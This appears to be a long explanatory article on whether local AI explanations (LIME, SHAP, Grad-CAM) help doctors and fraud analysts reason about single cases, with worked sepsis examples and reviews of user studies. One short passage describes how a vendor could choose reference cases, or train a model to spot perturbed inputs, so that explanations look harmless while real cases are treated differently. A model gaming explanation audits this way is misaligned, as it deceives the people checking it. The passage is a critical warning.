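# Explaining individual AI predictions to domain experts, and whether it improves their reasoning about the case

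## A prediction about one case and the reason given for it

Many professionals now work with software that makes predictions about single cases. A hospital system scores a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A bank's system scores a card payment for likely fraud. Some of these systems show only the score, while others add a local explanation, which is a reason for the model's output on that one case, such as a list of the test results that raised this patient's score. The explanation is meant to help a doctor or fraud analyst judge the case better than they would with the score alone.

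Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, describe a local explanation as an answer to why a model M predicted output y for input x. Most methods answer a narrower question by computing how much each feature of the input contributed. *Assessment of Performance, Interpretability, and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence–Based Health Technologies* notes that a global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general, typically through the overall importance of each feature. The systematic review *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* reports that health professionals care more about local explanations. This is probably because they treat individual patients.

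A prediction and the reason given for it are easy to confuse on a screen. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, a study of AI advice on COVID-19 patients, reports that 57% of the participating professionals gained no better critical understanding from explanations of why the model recommended a different action from their own. One suspected cause is the bar chart of feature importance. It ranks the features for one patient, and their order can change for the next, which makes little sense to a reader who thinks the chart describes the whole model.

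### An invented patient

A small example makes the difference concrete. It is invented, and no hospital should use it. Suppose a sepsis alarm computes

score = 0.10 + 0.10 (fever) + 0.15 (low blood pressure) + 0.20 (raised lactate) + 0.25 (low blood pressure and raised lactate together)

where each term in brackets counts only if the patient has that finding. Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when, among other things, the tissues get too little oxygen. The alarm sounds at 0.50. The patient has all three findings, so every term counts and the score is 0.80.

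The formula is a complete global explanation. A local explanation for this patient might be that low blood pressure and raised lactate, alone and in combination, supplied 0.60 of the 0.80. That explanation would be wrong for a second patient with fever and raised lactate but normal blood pressure, who scores 0.40 and sets off no alarm. The same finding can also matter more in one case than in another. Removing the raised lactate would lower the second patient's score by 0.20 but the first patient's by 0.45, because it would also remove the joint term.

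### How an expert reasons about a case

Case reasoning means working out from the particulars of one case what is true of it and what to do about it. A doctor at the bedside does this rather than adding up points. Little of it is deduction in the strict sense, where true premises guarantee the conclusion. Most of it is what the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction, which means proposing the explanation that would best account for an incomplete set of observations. Sherlock Holmes mostly reasons this way too, although he calls it deduction. *Not so elementary* gives the example of a friend who does not pick up the telephone. She may be avoiding the caller, she may not have heard it ring, or the caller may have dialled a wrong number.

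Deduction and induction come afterwards. *Toward an epistemic grounding of clinical reasoning* describes the cycle given in the medical literature, in which the clinician proposes hypotheses, deduces what else should be found if each is correct, then looks for those findings and keeps, revises or drops the hypothesis. One can describe this cycle as Bayesian updating, in which each finding shifts the probability of each diagnosis, but *Transforming clinical reasoning* points out that clinicians typically use rules of thumb or learned patterns rather than calculate the probabilities.

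For the invented patient, sepsis is the obvious hypothesis, but another is heavy internal bleeding in someone who also has a virus. If it is sepsis, there should be an infection somewhere, so the doctor examines the chest, the urine and any wounds. The blood count should fall if the patient is bleeding. The doctor may also know something the formula leaves out, such as that the patient fell down the stairs that morning.

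This kind of reasoning is comparative, and there is a standard way to measure the comparison. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues build their explanations on the weight of evidence, which for evidence e and two rival hypotheses h and h′ is

log [ P(e | h) / P(e | h′) ]

that is, the logarithm of how much more probable the evidence would be under one hypothesis than under the other. Add it to the logarithm of the prior odds and the result is the logarithm of the new odds. In their example a fever roughly doubles the odds that a patient has flu, so its weight is about log 2.

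Low blood pressure and raised lactate are strong evidence for sepsis over an ordinary viral fever. They are much weaker evidence for sepsis over heavy bleeding, which can cause both. So the two findings that raised the score most may do little to help the doctor decide between sepsis and bleeding. A list of contributions to the score does not show this, because it compares the patient's inputs with some other inputs rather than one diagnosis with another.

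### Why the program did it, and why it is right

A reason given with a prediction can be a reason for the output or a reason for a conclusion about the patient. "The score passed 0.50 because low blood pressure and raised lactate occurred together" is a reason for the output. It describes the formula, so it stays true even if the patient turns out to have been bleeding. "An infection has widened the blood vessels, so the pressure has dropped and the tissues are short of oxygen" is a reason for the conclusion, and could be true even if no computer had been involved. A sentence on a screen such as "high risk because of raised lactate" can be read as either kind of reason.

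Builders of medical software encountered this difference in the 1970s, when a group at Stanford developed MYCIN. It was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules drawn from specialists' knowledge, in this case about infections and antibiotics. Its explanations started as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe had added a command to display the rule in use, and the group realised that the same rule in plain English would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. Randall Davis then developed this into two commands, WHY and HOW.

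*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation with MYCIN. The program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. The organism is already known to be a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen. If the infection did not begin in hospital, a rule then gives strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. If the doctor types WHY again, the program explains why it is trying to determine the category. Typing HOW asks how the program established a fact. When the doctor types HOW about the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

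The rules MYCIN displayed were the rules it had run, so they explained its output about as well as one could ask. They were much weaker as reasons to accept its conclusions. For example, tetracycline settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, so one MYCIN rule forbids prescribing it to children under eight. The program could display this rule but did not contain the reason for it. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes running into such gaps when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. Physicians very often could not justify the rules they followed either.

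Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* describes a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug with a narrow margin between a useful dose and a poisonous one. The program could report that it had set a reduction factor of 0.75 because the patient's blood calcium was above 10. It could not report that high calcium makes the heart more prone to the rhythm disturbances that digitalis can also cause. The programmer had used that fact when writing the code but had no need to include it. Swartout solved this by having a second program write the first from a store of medical facts and record each step, which preserved the justification.

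That remedy does not work for models that learn from data. A neural network has no rule to print, and no specialist chose its millions of numerical settings for reasons that could be recorded. Developers therefore compute explanations after the fact, usually by changing the inputs and watching the output. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods, and they bring back the old ambiguity. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that SHAP-type scores can be computed in two ways, one that sticks to what the model does and one that follows the patterns in the data. It finds that credit risk and biological discovery call for different ones.

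The reason a system produced an output may be less useful to the person affected than arguments for the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that a person contesting a refused loan needs arguments to answer, which an account of the credit-scoring system's internals does not supply. A doctor arguably has use for both. Learning that the alarm rested on a lactate value lets the doctor notice that the sample was mislabelled, but it does not help much with deciding between sepsis and bleeding.

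### Faithfulness

A reason given for an output can itself be false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the model's output, should be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Suppose the doctor reads on the screen that the alarm sounded because of an infected surgical wound. The explanation is plausible, since such a wound is a good reason to suspect sepsis, but it is unfaithful because the formula has no term for wounds. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the prediction.

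One common test, called erasure, is to remove the feature that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. Without raised lactate, the invented patient scores 0.35, which is too low to trigger the alarm. Without fever, the score is still 0.70, so an explanation that named fever as the main reason would fail the test. This is easy to check with a five-term formula, but for large models researchers have only indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg would also replace the yes-or-no question with whether an explanation is faithful enough for its intended use, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something and will be wrong for some inputs.

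An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the highlighted words, which look sensible, and distrust the punctuation, so their decisions would improve even though the highlights didn't show how the model reached its predictions.

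*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlights from LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlights placed on random words raised it by 7, with overlapping margins of error, so better accuracy doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Nor does a faithful explanation guarantee better accuracy. If the output is wrong, a faithful explanation still gives the expert a reason to accept the wrong answer, unless they spot what is wrong with it.

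### What an experiment has to compare

To find out whether an explanation helps, an experiment needs three conditions: experts judge the cases unaided, with the prediction alone, and with the prediction and its explanation. Comparing the first two conditions gives the effect of the prediction, but only comparing the last two isolates the effect of the explanation. Guo and colleagues call the difference between the last two the explanation's behavioural value. It is the average score of people's decisions with the explanation minus the average score for the same case and prediction without it, and it can be negative.

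A study can overstate the benefit of an explanation if it doesn't also test the AI's recommendation alone. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked online workers to judge whether plates of food exceeded a given share of fat. Participants were right 46% of the time unaided, 68% with a simulated AI's recommendation, and 74% with both a recommendation and an explanation. Without the recommendation-only group, the study would have reported a gain of 28 points, of which 22 came from the recommendation.

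The evidence for the remaining 6 points is weaker than it looks. Only 19 people saw the recommendation alone, and the significance test treats about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same main results. The participants were lay people, so the study is a better guide to method than to what doctors would do.

Accuracy alone is an imperfect measure of reasoning. The simulated AI was right on three-quarters of the plates, so a participant who copied every answer without looking at the food would have scored 75%, slightly better than the group with explanations. The cases where the model is wrong are the ones that show whether people are reasoning. Researchers call it appropriate reliance when people follow the model where it is right and override it where it is wrong, and overreliance when they follow it where it is wrong.

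Buçinca and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation. One showed four similar plates of food that the AI had put in the same class, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. When the AI was right, participants did about equally well with either explanation. When it was wrong, those who saw similar plates got 63% right, compared with 48% for those who saw ingredient lists. But 65% of participants placed more trust in the AI that listed ingredients, and 63% preferred it. A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the explanation that led to more errors when the AI was wrong. In a separate task, where participants only had to guess what the AI would decide, they preferred the similar plates.

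Many studies of explanations measure only questionnaire responses. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021), 80 students played patients whose simulated diagnostic program first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome and later changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease. Local explanations made the students more satisfied around the time of the change. That may be useful in a service for patients, but the students made no diagnosis, so the result doesn't show whether explanations improved anyone's reasoning. Trust is a poor substitute for measuring reasoning because more trust is an improvement only when the model is trustworthy. Confidence is a poor substitute too. In an experiment by Green and Chen, cited by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who were more confident in their performance tended to do worse.

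People are not good at telling whether an explanation has helped them, even when it comes from another person. Hegdé and Bart (2018), in *Making Expert Decisions Easier to Fathom*, trained volunteers to sort unfamiliar computer-generated shapes into two categories and had them write a reason for each decision. The reasons modestly helped untrained volunteers sort the shapes. Neither group could reliably predict which reasons would help, and the untrained volunteers rated the same reason higher when told an expert had written it.

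## Scoring what each feature of the case contributed

When the data for a case are in a table, such as laboratory results or the details of a card payment, the usual local explanation is a feature attribution, which scores each input feature's contribution to the prediction. The expert typically sees a short bar chart, with one colour for features that raised the prediction and another for features that lowered it. Most of these charts come from LIME and SHAP. The two methods differ in the changes they try on the case and in how they average the results, which can change which feature appears at the top of the chart.

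### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs no access to the inside of the model. It only has to send the model inputs and read the outputs. The idea is that even a complicated model may behave simply close to one particular case, much as a curve looks straight under enough magnification. To explain one prediction, LIME takes four steps:

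1. It makes many altered copies of the case by switching off features at random, for example by deleting words from a text.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a linear formula to the weighted results, using only a few features, and reports the coefficients as the explanation.

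In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

where f is the model, z runs over the altered copies and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In practice the penalty is a cap on the number of features. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ is a width that the developer picks. A small σ means that only very similar copies count.

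Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor who sees that a model predicted flu because of sneezing and headache, with the absence of fatigue counting against it, and who can then judge whether to believe the prediction. Their most convincing demonstration instead exposed a flaw in a text classifier, which separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This discovery is valuable to a developer, who can clean the data and retrain the model. It is less clear how it helps someone judge a single post, apart from giving them a reason to ignore the model.

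LIME's inventors, Ribeiro and colleagues, also acknowledge that no linear formula will describe the model faithfully if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case. LIME can estimate how badly the formula fits, and they suggest showing users that estimate.

### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP starts from a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. The Shapley value of feature i is

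φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S. There is an easier way to say this. Add the features one at a time, in every possible order, note how much the output changes when feature i arrives, and take the average.

A model usually can't run with inputs missing, so the method has to fill in values for the features it hasn't added yet. The simplest way is to take those values from a reference case, which is the case or set of cases against which the method measures a feature's contribution.

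The invented sepsis patient, who has fever, low blood pressure and raised lactate, scores 0.80. The reference case, a patient with no findings, scores 0.10. Fever contributes 0.10 wherever it comes in the order in which findings are added. Lactate contributes 0.20 if it is added before low blood pressure, but 0.45 if it is added afterwards, because that figure includes the joint term of 0.25. Each happens in half of the possible orders, so lactate's Shapley value is the average, 0.325. Blood pressure likewise gets the average of 0.15 and 0.40, which is 0.275. Lactate and blood pressure therefore each get half of the joint term.

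These three values and the reference score add up to exactly 0.80. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this property local accuracy:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

with φ₀ the output for the reference case. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have this property along with two others. One is that a missing feature gets a score of zero. The other, consistency, is that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. SHAP's users often take this proof as a reason to trust its charts. But the scores are unique only after somebody has decided what v(S) means, and the theorem does not help with that decision.

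The exact calculation is hopeless for realistic models. The fraud model in the experiments below had 111 features, which makes more than 10³³ possible sets. SHAP therefore estimates. It can sample some of the orders, or it can use Kernel SHAP, which is LIME's regression with a different weight for a copy that keeps s of the M features:

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or M, which forces the fitted formula to match the model exactly at both the reference case and the real one. Lundberg and Lee showed that this weighting makes the regression return Shapley values, and that LIME's weights, which its inventors picked by rule of thumb, do not. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews these estimators along with faster ones designed for particular types of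 model.

The reference is usually an average over many patients. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output over cases that share the known feature values. They approximate it by filling in the other values from the training data as if the features were unrelated. Chen and colleagues' distinction between being true to the model and true to the data depends on how these values are filled in. If they come only from patients who share the known values, a test result that the model ignores can still get a nonzero score because it tends to occur with one that the model uses.

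### Four charts for one patient

Now suppose the alarm runs on a ward where raised lactate is normal, and the developer chooses a reference patient with raised lactate and nothing else, who scores 0.30. Lactate no longer distinguishes the patient from the reference, so its Shapley value drops to zero, and blood pressure's value includes the whole joint term. LIME's results also change with the width of its neighbourhood.

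| Method and setting | Fever | Low blood pressure | Raised lactate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, reference case with no findings | 0.10 | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.70 |
| Shapley, reference case with raised lactate | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |
| LIME, all eight possible copies weighted equally | 0.10 | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.70 |
| LIME, weights concentrated tightly around the patient | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

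With equal weights, LIME reproduces the first row because the formula combines findings only in pairs. If a term required all three findings, Shapley would give each finding a third of that term, and LIME would give each a quarter. Even with equal weights, LIME lacks local accuracy, because its fitted formula gives this patient 0.7375 instead of 0.80. In the narrow version, only the copies with a single finding removed matter. Removing either low blood pressure or lactate also removes their joint term, so LIME counts that term twice and the scores add up to more than the patient's whole score.

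These rows contain no mistakes. The first compares the patient with a healthy one and the second with a typical patient on that ward, and both comparisons are sensible. But the stated main reason depends on which comparison is used, and the doctor never sees that setting. A doctor who reads that lactate was the main reason might send a second sample to the laboratory, while one who reads that it was blood pressure might check the cuff.

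Even a moderate choice of reference can change the order of the scores. Suppose the reference is a group of patients, some with raised lactate and the rest with no findings. Averaged over the group, the score for blood pressure exceeds the score for lactate once more than one patient in nine has raised lactate.

Doctors may also misread the first row in a second way. Without the low blood pressure, the patient would score 0.40, below the threshold of 0.50, and the alarm would stay silent. But a doctor who sees a score of 0.275 for low blood pressure may subtract it from 0.80, get 0.525, and conclude that the alarm would have sounded anyway. Scores that add up cannot also show what would happen if each finding were absent, at least when findings work in combination.

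### Disagreement and impossibility

Real models show the same effects. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues found that LIME, Kernel SHAP and a third method frequently contradicted one another on four real datasets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods widely treated as interchangeable, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

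*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also defends the methods, arguing that two of them compute different quantities if they use different reference cases or fill in missing features differently, so "it would be strange if they agreed". It proposes calling a method unstable only if rerunning it with the same settings changes the order of the features. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly traces disagreement to how a method replaces the features it removes and how it treats interactions between features. In the table, the first two rows differ in how they replace removed features, and the last two in how they treat interactions. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it gives little help to a doctor who sees one chart and no settings.

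Better engineering will not remove the whole problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a proof that no attribution method can satisfy all three of completeness (the scores add up to the output), linearity (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores) and a criterion of faithfulness. The mistaken subtraction above is a small example of this kind of conflict.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and place every feature in order. If two features carry much the same information, some equally good models will rely more on one and some more on the other, so any fixed order is wrong about some of those models. In their example, a credit model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, and retraining it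 with a different random seed may change which of the two ranks as "most important". Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in the proof language Lean. They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68%.

Their remedy is to average the scores over 25 or more retrained models and report a tie between features whose order keeps changing. A bank could do this, but the result would describe a family of models rather than the one used to refuse the loan. The theorem and the survey also concern a feature's importance across a whole model, so they apply only indirectly to single cases.

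*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares the SHAP feature rankings of models that give identical predictions. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, the rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, but models built from decision trees often disagreed with linear models, which cannot represent interactions between features.

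The sepsis alarm can show how this happens. Replace its formula with

score = 0.05 (fever) + 0.40 (low blood pressure) + 0.30 (raised lactate)

and keep the threshold at 0.50. The new formula sounds the alarm for exactly the same patients as the old one. Measured against a patient with no findings, though, its main reason is blood pressure, where the old formula's was lactate. Neither explanation is unfaithful. If the doctor wants to know about the patient rather than the software, it is hard to see why the choice between two equivalent programs should matter.

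This freedom can also be abused. A vendor who wants to play down a feature can pick a reference case that shares it, which shrinks the feature's score. A developer could also exploit the altered copies. Many of them describe patients who could not exist, so a model could learn to recognise them and give harmless-looking predictions, while treating real patients differently. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experiments showing that manipulated explanations can increase people's trust in biased models.

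### More realistic neighbours

One way to address some of these problems is to use domain knowledge when making the copies. Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI*, tried this on a model that classifies the movements of fishing vessels, for example as trawling or lying at anchor. Its features include the minimum, lower quartile, median and upper quartile of a vessel's speed. These must be in ascending order, but a program that alters each one separately can produce a vessel whose minimum speed is above its median.

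Cappuccio and colleagues wrote a generator that respects such rules. The average distance between the copies and the original fell from 119 to 2.2, and a measure of how far the copies depart from real data fell from 112 to 14. But in a second case, on COVID-19 levels in Spanish provinces, the distance was about the same as with random changes and the departure from real data was larger, although charts of the individual features looked more plausible.

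Cappuccio and colleagues expected more realistic neighbours to produce better explanations, but report that this hypothesis "was not confirmed". The explanations became shorter, but many still made little sense to someone who knows how epidemics develop. They attribute this to the explanation algorithm, which looks for the smallest set of features that separates two outcomes and ignores how those features depend on one another. The algorithm they used produces if-then rules and is not LIME, so LIME with realistic neighbours might do better. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that unrealistic neighbours are the main problem.

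### Reading the chart

A technically sound chart is useful only if its readers understand it. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals liked SHAP's coloured bars and found them quick to read. But one clinician said they did not know what a SHAP value is, and others found the axis labels unclear until somebody explained them. Participants also asked for the normal range of each measurement, which would help them assess the patient rather than understand the score.

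Some of the approval came from clinicians agreeing with the explanation. One said that the top feature, a blood marker of heart strain, "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Seeing a model rely on sensible features is reassuring, but an explanation that repeats a doctor's first guess may add little to their reasoning.

In a pilot, Jalali and colleagues noticed that people tended to read their own ideas about a label such as "crime rate" into the chart, instead of reading what LIME or SHAP displayed. They had to rename the features F1 to F5 before they could test understanding. Their 46 participants had technical training but were not experts in house prices, the subject of the test. Participants understood SHAP charts significantly less well for cases near the model's decision boundary, where the model is least certain and a company is most likely to ask for a human opinion.

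The way an explanation is presented can matter more than the method that produced it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method that removes one feature at a time, using members of the public and medical students as participants. They found the simpler method easier to understand and trusted it more, largely because they preferred text to charts. The study collected ratings but not decisions.

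### Two experiments with fraud analysts

Early evidence that SHAP helps professionals came from a study of five anaesthetists. They predicted dangerous drops in blood oxygen from recorded operations, and did better with a model and its SHAP explanations than unaided. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* that the study didn't test how the anaesthetists did with the model's prediction alone.

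The first fraud experiment did include that comparison. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional analysts, who already worked with an online retailer's fraud system, review real transactions that were hard for the model to classify. The analysts saw some transactions with only the transaction data, some with the model's score as well, and some with the score and an explanation listing six features. The explanations came from LIME, a version of SHAP for tree models, or TreeInterpreter, another method for tree models.

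The analysts were right on 62.0% of transactions when they saw only the data, 51.0% when they also saw the score, and between 56.5% and 59.7% when they were given explanations as well. They were fastest with the score but no explanation, or with TreeInterpreter, at 43 to 45 seconds per transaction, compared with almost a minute with only the data. The score seems to have made the analysts careless. Explanations may have partly corrected this, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and with 200 to 300 transactions per condition it could easily be noise.

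In the study, the three methods also explained the same deployed model differently. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, SHAP used 89 and TreeInterpreter used 107. A single feature appeared in 89.7% of LIME's explanations. An analyst who reads nearly the same reason for every transaction will learn little about any of them. Even SHAP and TreeInterpreter, both designed for tree models, shared only 53% of their listed features.

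Amarasinghe and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and new transactions, and made it more like the real job. They used the actual fraud rate of 15%, whereas Jesus and colleagues had selected transactions so that half were fraudulent. Analysts could now pass a doubtful transaction to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Each condition had 500 transactions. Two of the conditions were placebos, in which the "explanation" listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the transaction's timestamp.

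Amarasinghe and colleagues also changed the main measure from accuracy to the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. A missed fraud cost three times the value of the transaction, and a wrongly blocked sale cost 0.8 times its value, which allows for customers who pay another way or never come back.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost (%) | Accuracy (%) | Fraud caught (%) | Average time (s) |
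|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9 | 82.2 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7 | 81.9 | 38.4 | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 80.9 | 40.5 | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0 | 82.7 | 38.7 | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7 | 81.2 | 29.9 | 62.2 |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding an explanation slowed them down again and did not significantly change the money lost, the accuracy or the share of fraud caught. Analysts shown random features as a placebo decided about as well as those shown real explanations, even though they rated the placebo information as much poorer.

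LIME had the highest accuracy in the table but also the largest loss of revenue, so the choice of measure matters. Because 15% of the cases were fraudulent, an analyst who approved everything would be 85% accurate while catching no fraud, so accuracy can be high even when analysts are too lenient. Analysts were also most likely to say they were sure of their decisions when they used LIME, doing so 36% of the time, compared with 24% with the score alone.

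The score lowered accuracy in the first study and raised it in the second, and the share of fraud probably explains much of this difference. Analysts in the first study approved roughly three-quarters of the transactions or more in every condition, which is reasonable when 15% are fraudulent but not when half are. Amarasinghe and colleagues also suspect that expectations from daily work misled the analysts in that study. Neither study found that adding explanations to the score reliably improved decisions, although their summaries make the results look further apart. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier gain in accuracy as statistically significant, but according to the text of the earlier study, the gain over the score alone was not.

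Neither study can rule one out either, because both rest on the same three analysts. Each condition of the second study contained only about 75 frauds, so the drop in fraud caught, from 49% to around 40%, could be real harm or chance. The analysts also went through the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last, so they may have learned to ignore that part of the screen by the time they saw the placebos.

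In interviews afterwards, the analysts said the explanations helped them find the relevant parts of a transaction. They wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features had related to past decisions. They also suggested using the explanation to rearrange the screen so the important details came first and they could skip the rest.

### Insulin doses

In a more recent experiment, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) explained a model's insulin dose recommendations for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Instead of ordinary Shapley values, they used an extension designed to score pairs of features as well as single ones. For the invented sepsis patient, compared with a patient with no findings, this method would give scores of 0.10 for fever, 0.15 for blood pressure, 0.20 for lactate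 and 0.25 for the pair, which recovers the formula exactly.

They also had specialists review the explanations and turned their objections into constraints on the scores. For example, one patient's lunchtime insulin had dropped from 6 units to 3, and the blood glucose after lunch had then risen. The original method scored this combination as a reason for a lower dose, which is medically backwards. The constrained version scored it as a reason for a higher dose. Specialists judged 74.3% of the items in the final explanations fully correct, up from 52.5%.

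The explanations became more plausible, but they may not have become more faithful to the model. If the model really had treated the glucose reading backwards, the original explanation exposed a fault that the corrected one hides from the doctor.

Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 patients, first unaided, then with the recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation, with at least a week between rounds. Measured against doses set by a panel of three specialists, their average error was 1.14 units unaided, 1.01 with the recommendation and 0.89 with the explanation as well. The overall improvement was statistically significant, but the 0.12-unit improvement from adding the explanation was not. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, since the clinicians saw the same patients three times, with the conditions in the same order. The four junior clinicians accounted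 for most of the improvement, and the four senior ones hardly changed.

Confidence rose at every step, from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10, among both senior and junior clinicians. So the senior clinicians became more confident in doses that were about as accurate as before.

In a test on ten cases, He and colleagues also shuffled the scores among the features without telling the clinicians, which made the explanations medically wrong. The recommended doses still came from the model. The benefit of the system shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior doctors. Unlike the fraud analysts, these clinicians seem to have read the explanations closely enough for the content to matter. The extent of the harm is harder to judge, because the measure of benefit combined the accuracy of the dose with the doctor's confidence. A doctor who became less confident after reading a nonsensical explanation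 would score worse, although that is arguably the right reaction.

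## Heat maps and named diagnostic signs on medical images

A bar chart works for a patient with three findings, but not for an image. The brain scans in one experiment below have about two million points in each of four sequences, and no single point means anything to a neurosurgeon. Developers therefore usually show the scores as a heat map laid over the image, with red where a region contributed most to the prediction and blue where it contributed little. The main alternative covered here is a concept-based explanation, which explains the prediction using named signs that doctors already look for, such as black dots around the edge of a mole.

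### How Grad-CAM draws a heat map

Many image models are convolutional neural networks, which learn a large number of pattern detectors from training images. Each detector in the last convolutional layer produces a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern occurs in each part of the image. The final layers combine these grids into a score for each diagnosis.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, works backwards from that score. It is the most common method in the 51 studies that Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, where it appears 20 times. It takes five steps:

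1. Run the network on the image, and keep the grids from the last convolutional layer and the score for one diagnosis.
2. For each grid, calculate how much the score would rise if the number in each cell rose slightly, and average this over the cells. The average is the detector's weight.
3. Multiply each grid by its weight and add the grids together, cell by cell.
4. Replace negative totals with zero.
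5. Stretch the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

In symbols, with y for the score and Aₖ(i, j) for the number that detector k has in cell (i, j), the weight and the heat map are

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat(i, j) = max [ 0, Σ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) ]

where Z is the number of cells, the first sum runs over the cells and the second over the detectors.

ResNet-50, the network used in both dermatology experiments below, reduces an image 224 pixels wide to a 7-by-7 grid. The heat map therefore starts as 49 numbers, and its smooth contours come from stretching that grid to the size of the image.

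### What the model found there

An invented example shows what information the sum in step 3 discards. Two models divide a photograph of a mole into four cells and use the same three detectors, but they give the detectors different weights for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

| Detector | Where it responds | Strength | Weight in model A | Weight in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black dots at the edge | Lower left | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
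| Surgeon's ink mark | Lower left | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Regular, symmetrical pattern | Upper right | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the lower left, model A gets 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.0, and model B gets 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.0. The heat maps are identical, although model A relies mainly on a sign of melanoma and model B mainly on ink. The upper right gets −1.5 in both models, which step 4 turns into zero, so the evidence against melanoma looks the same on the screen as empty skin.

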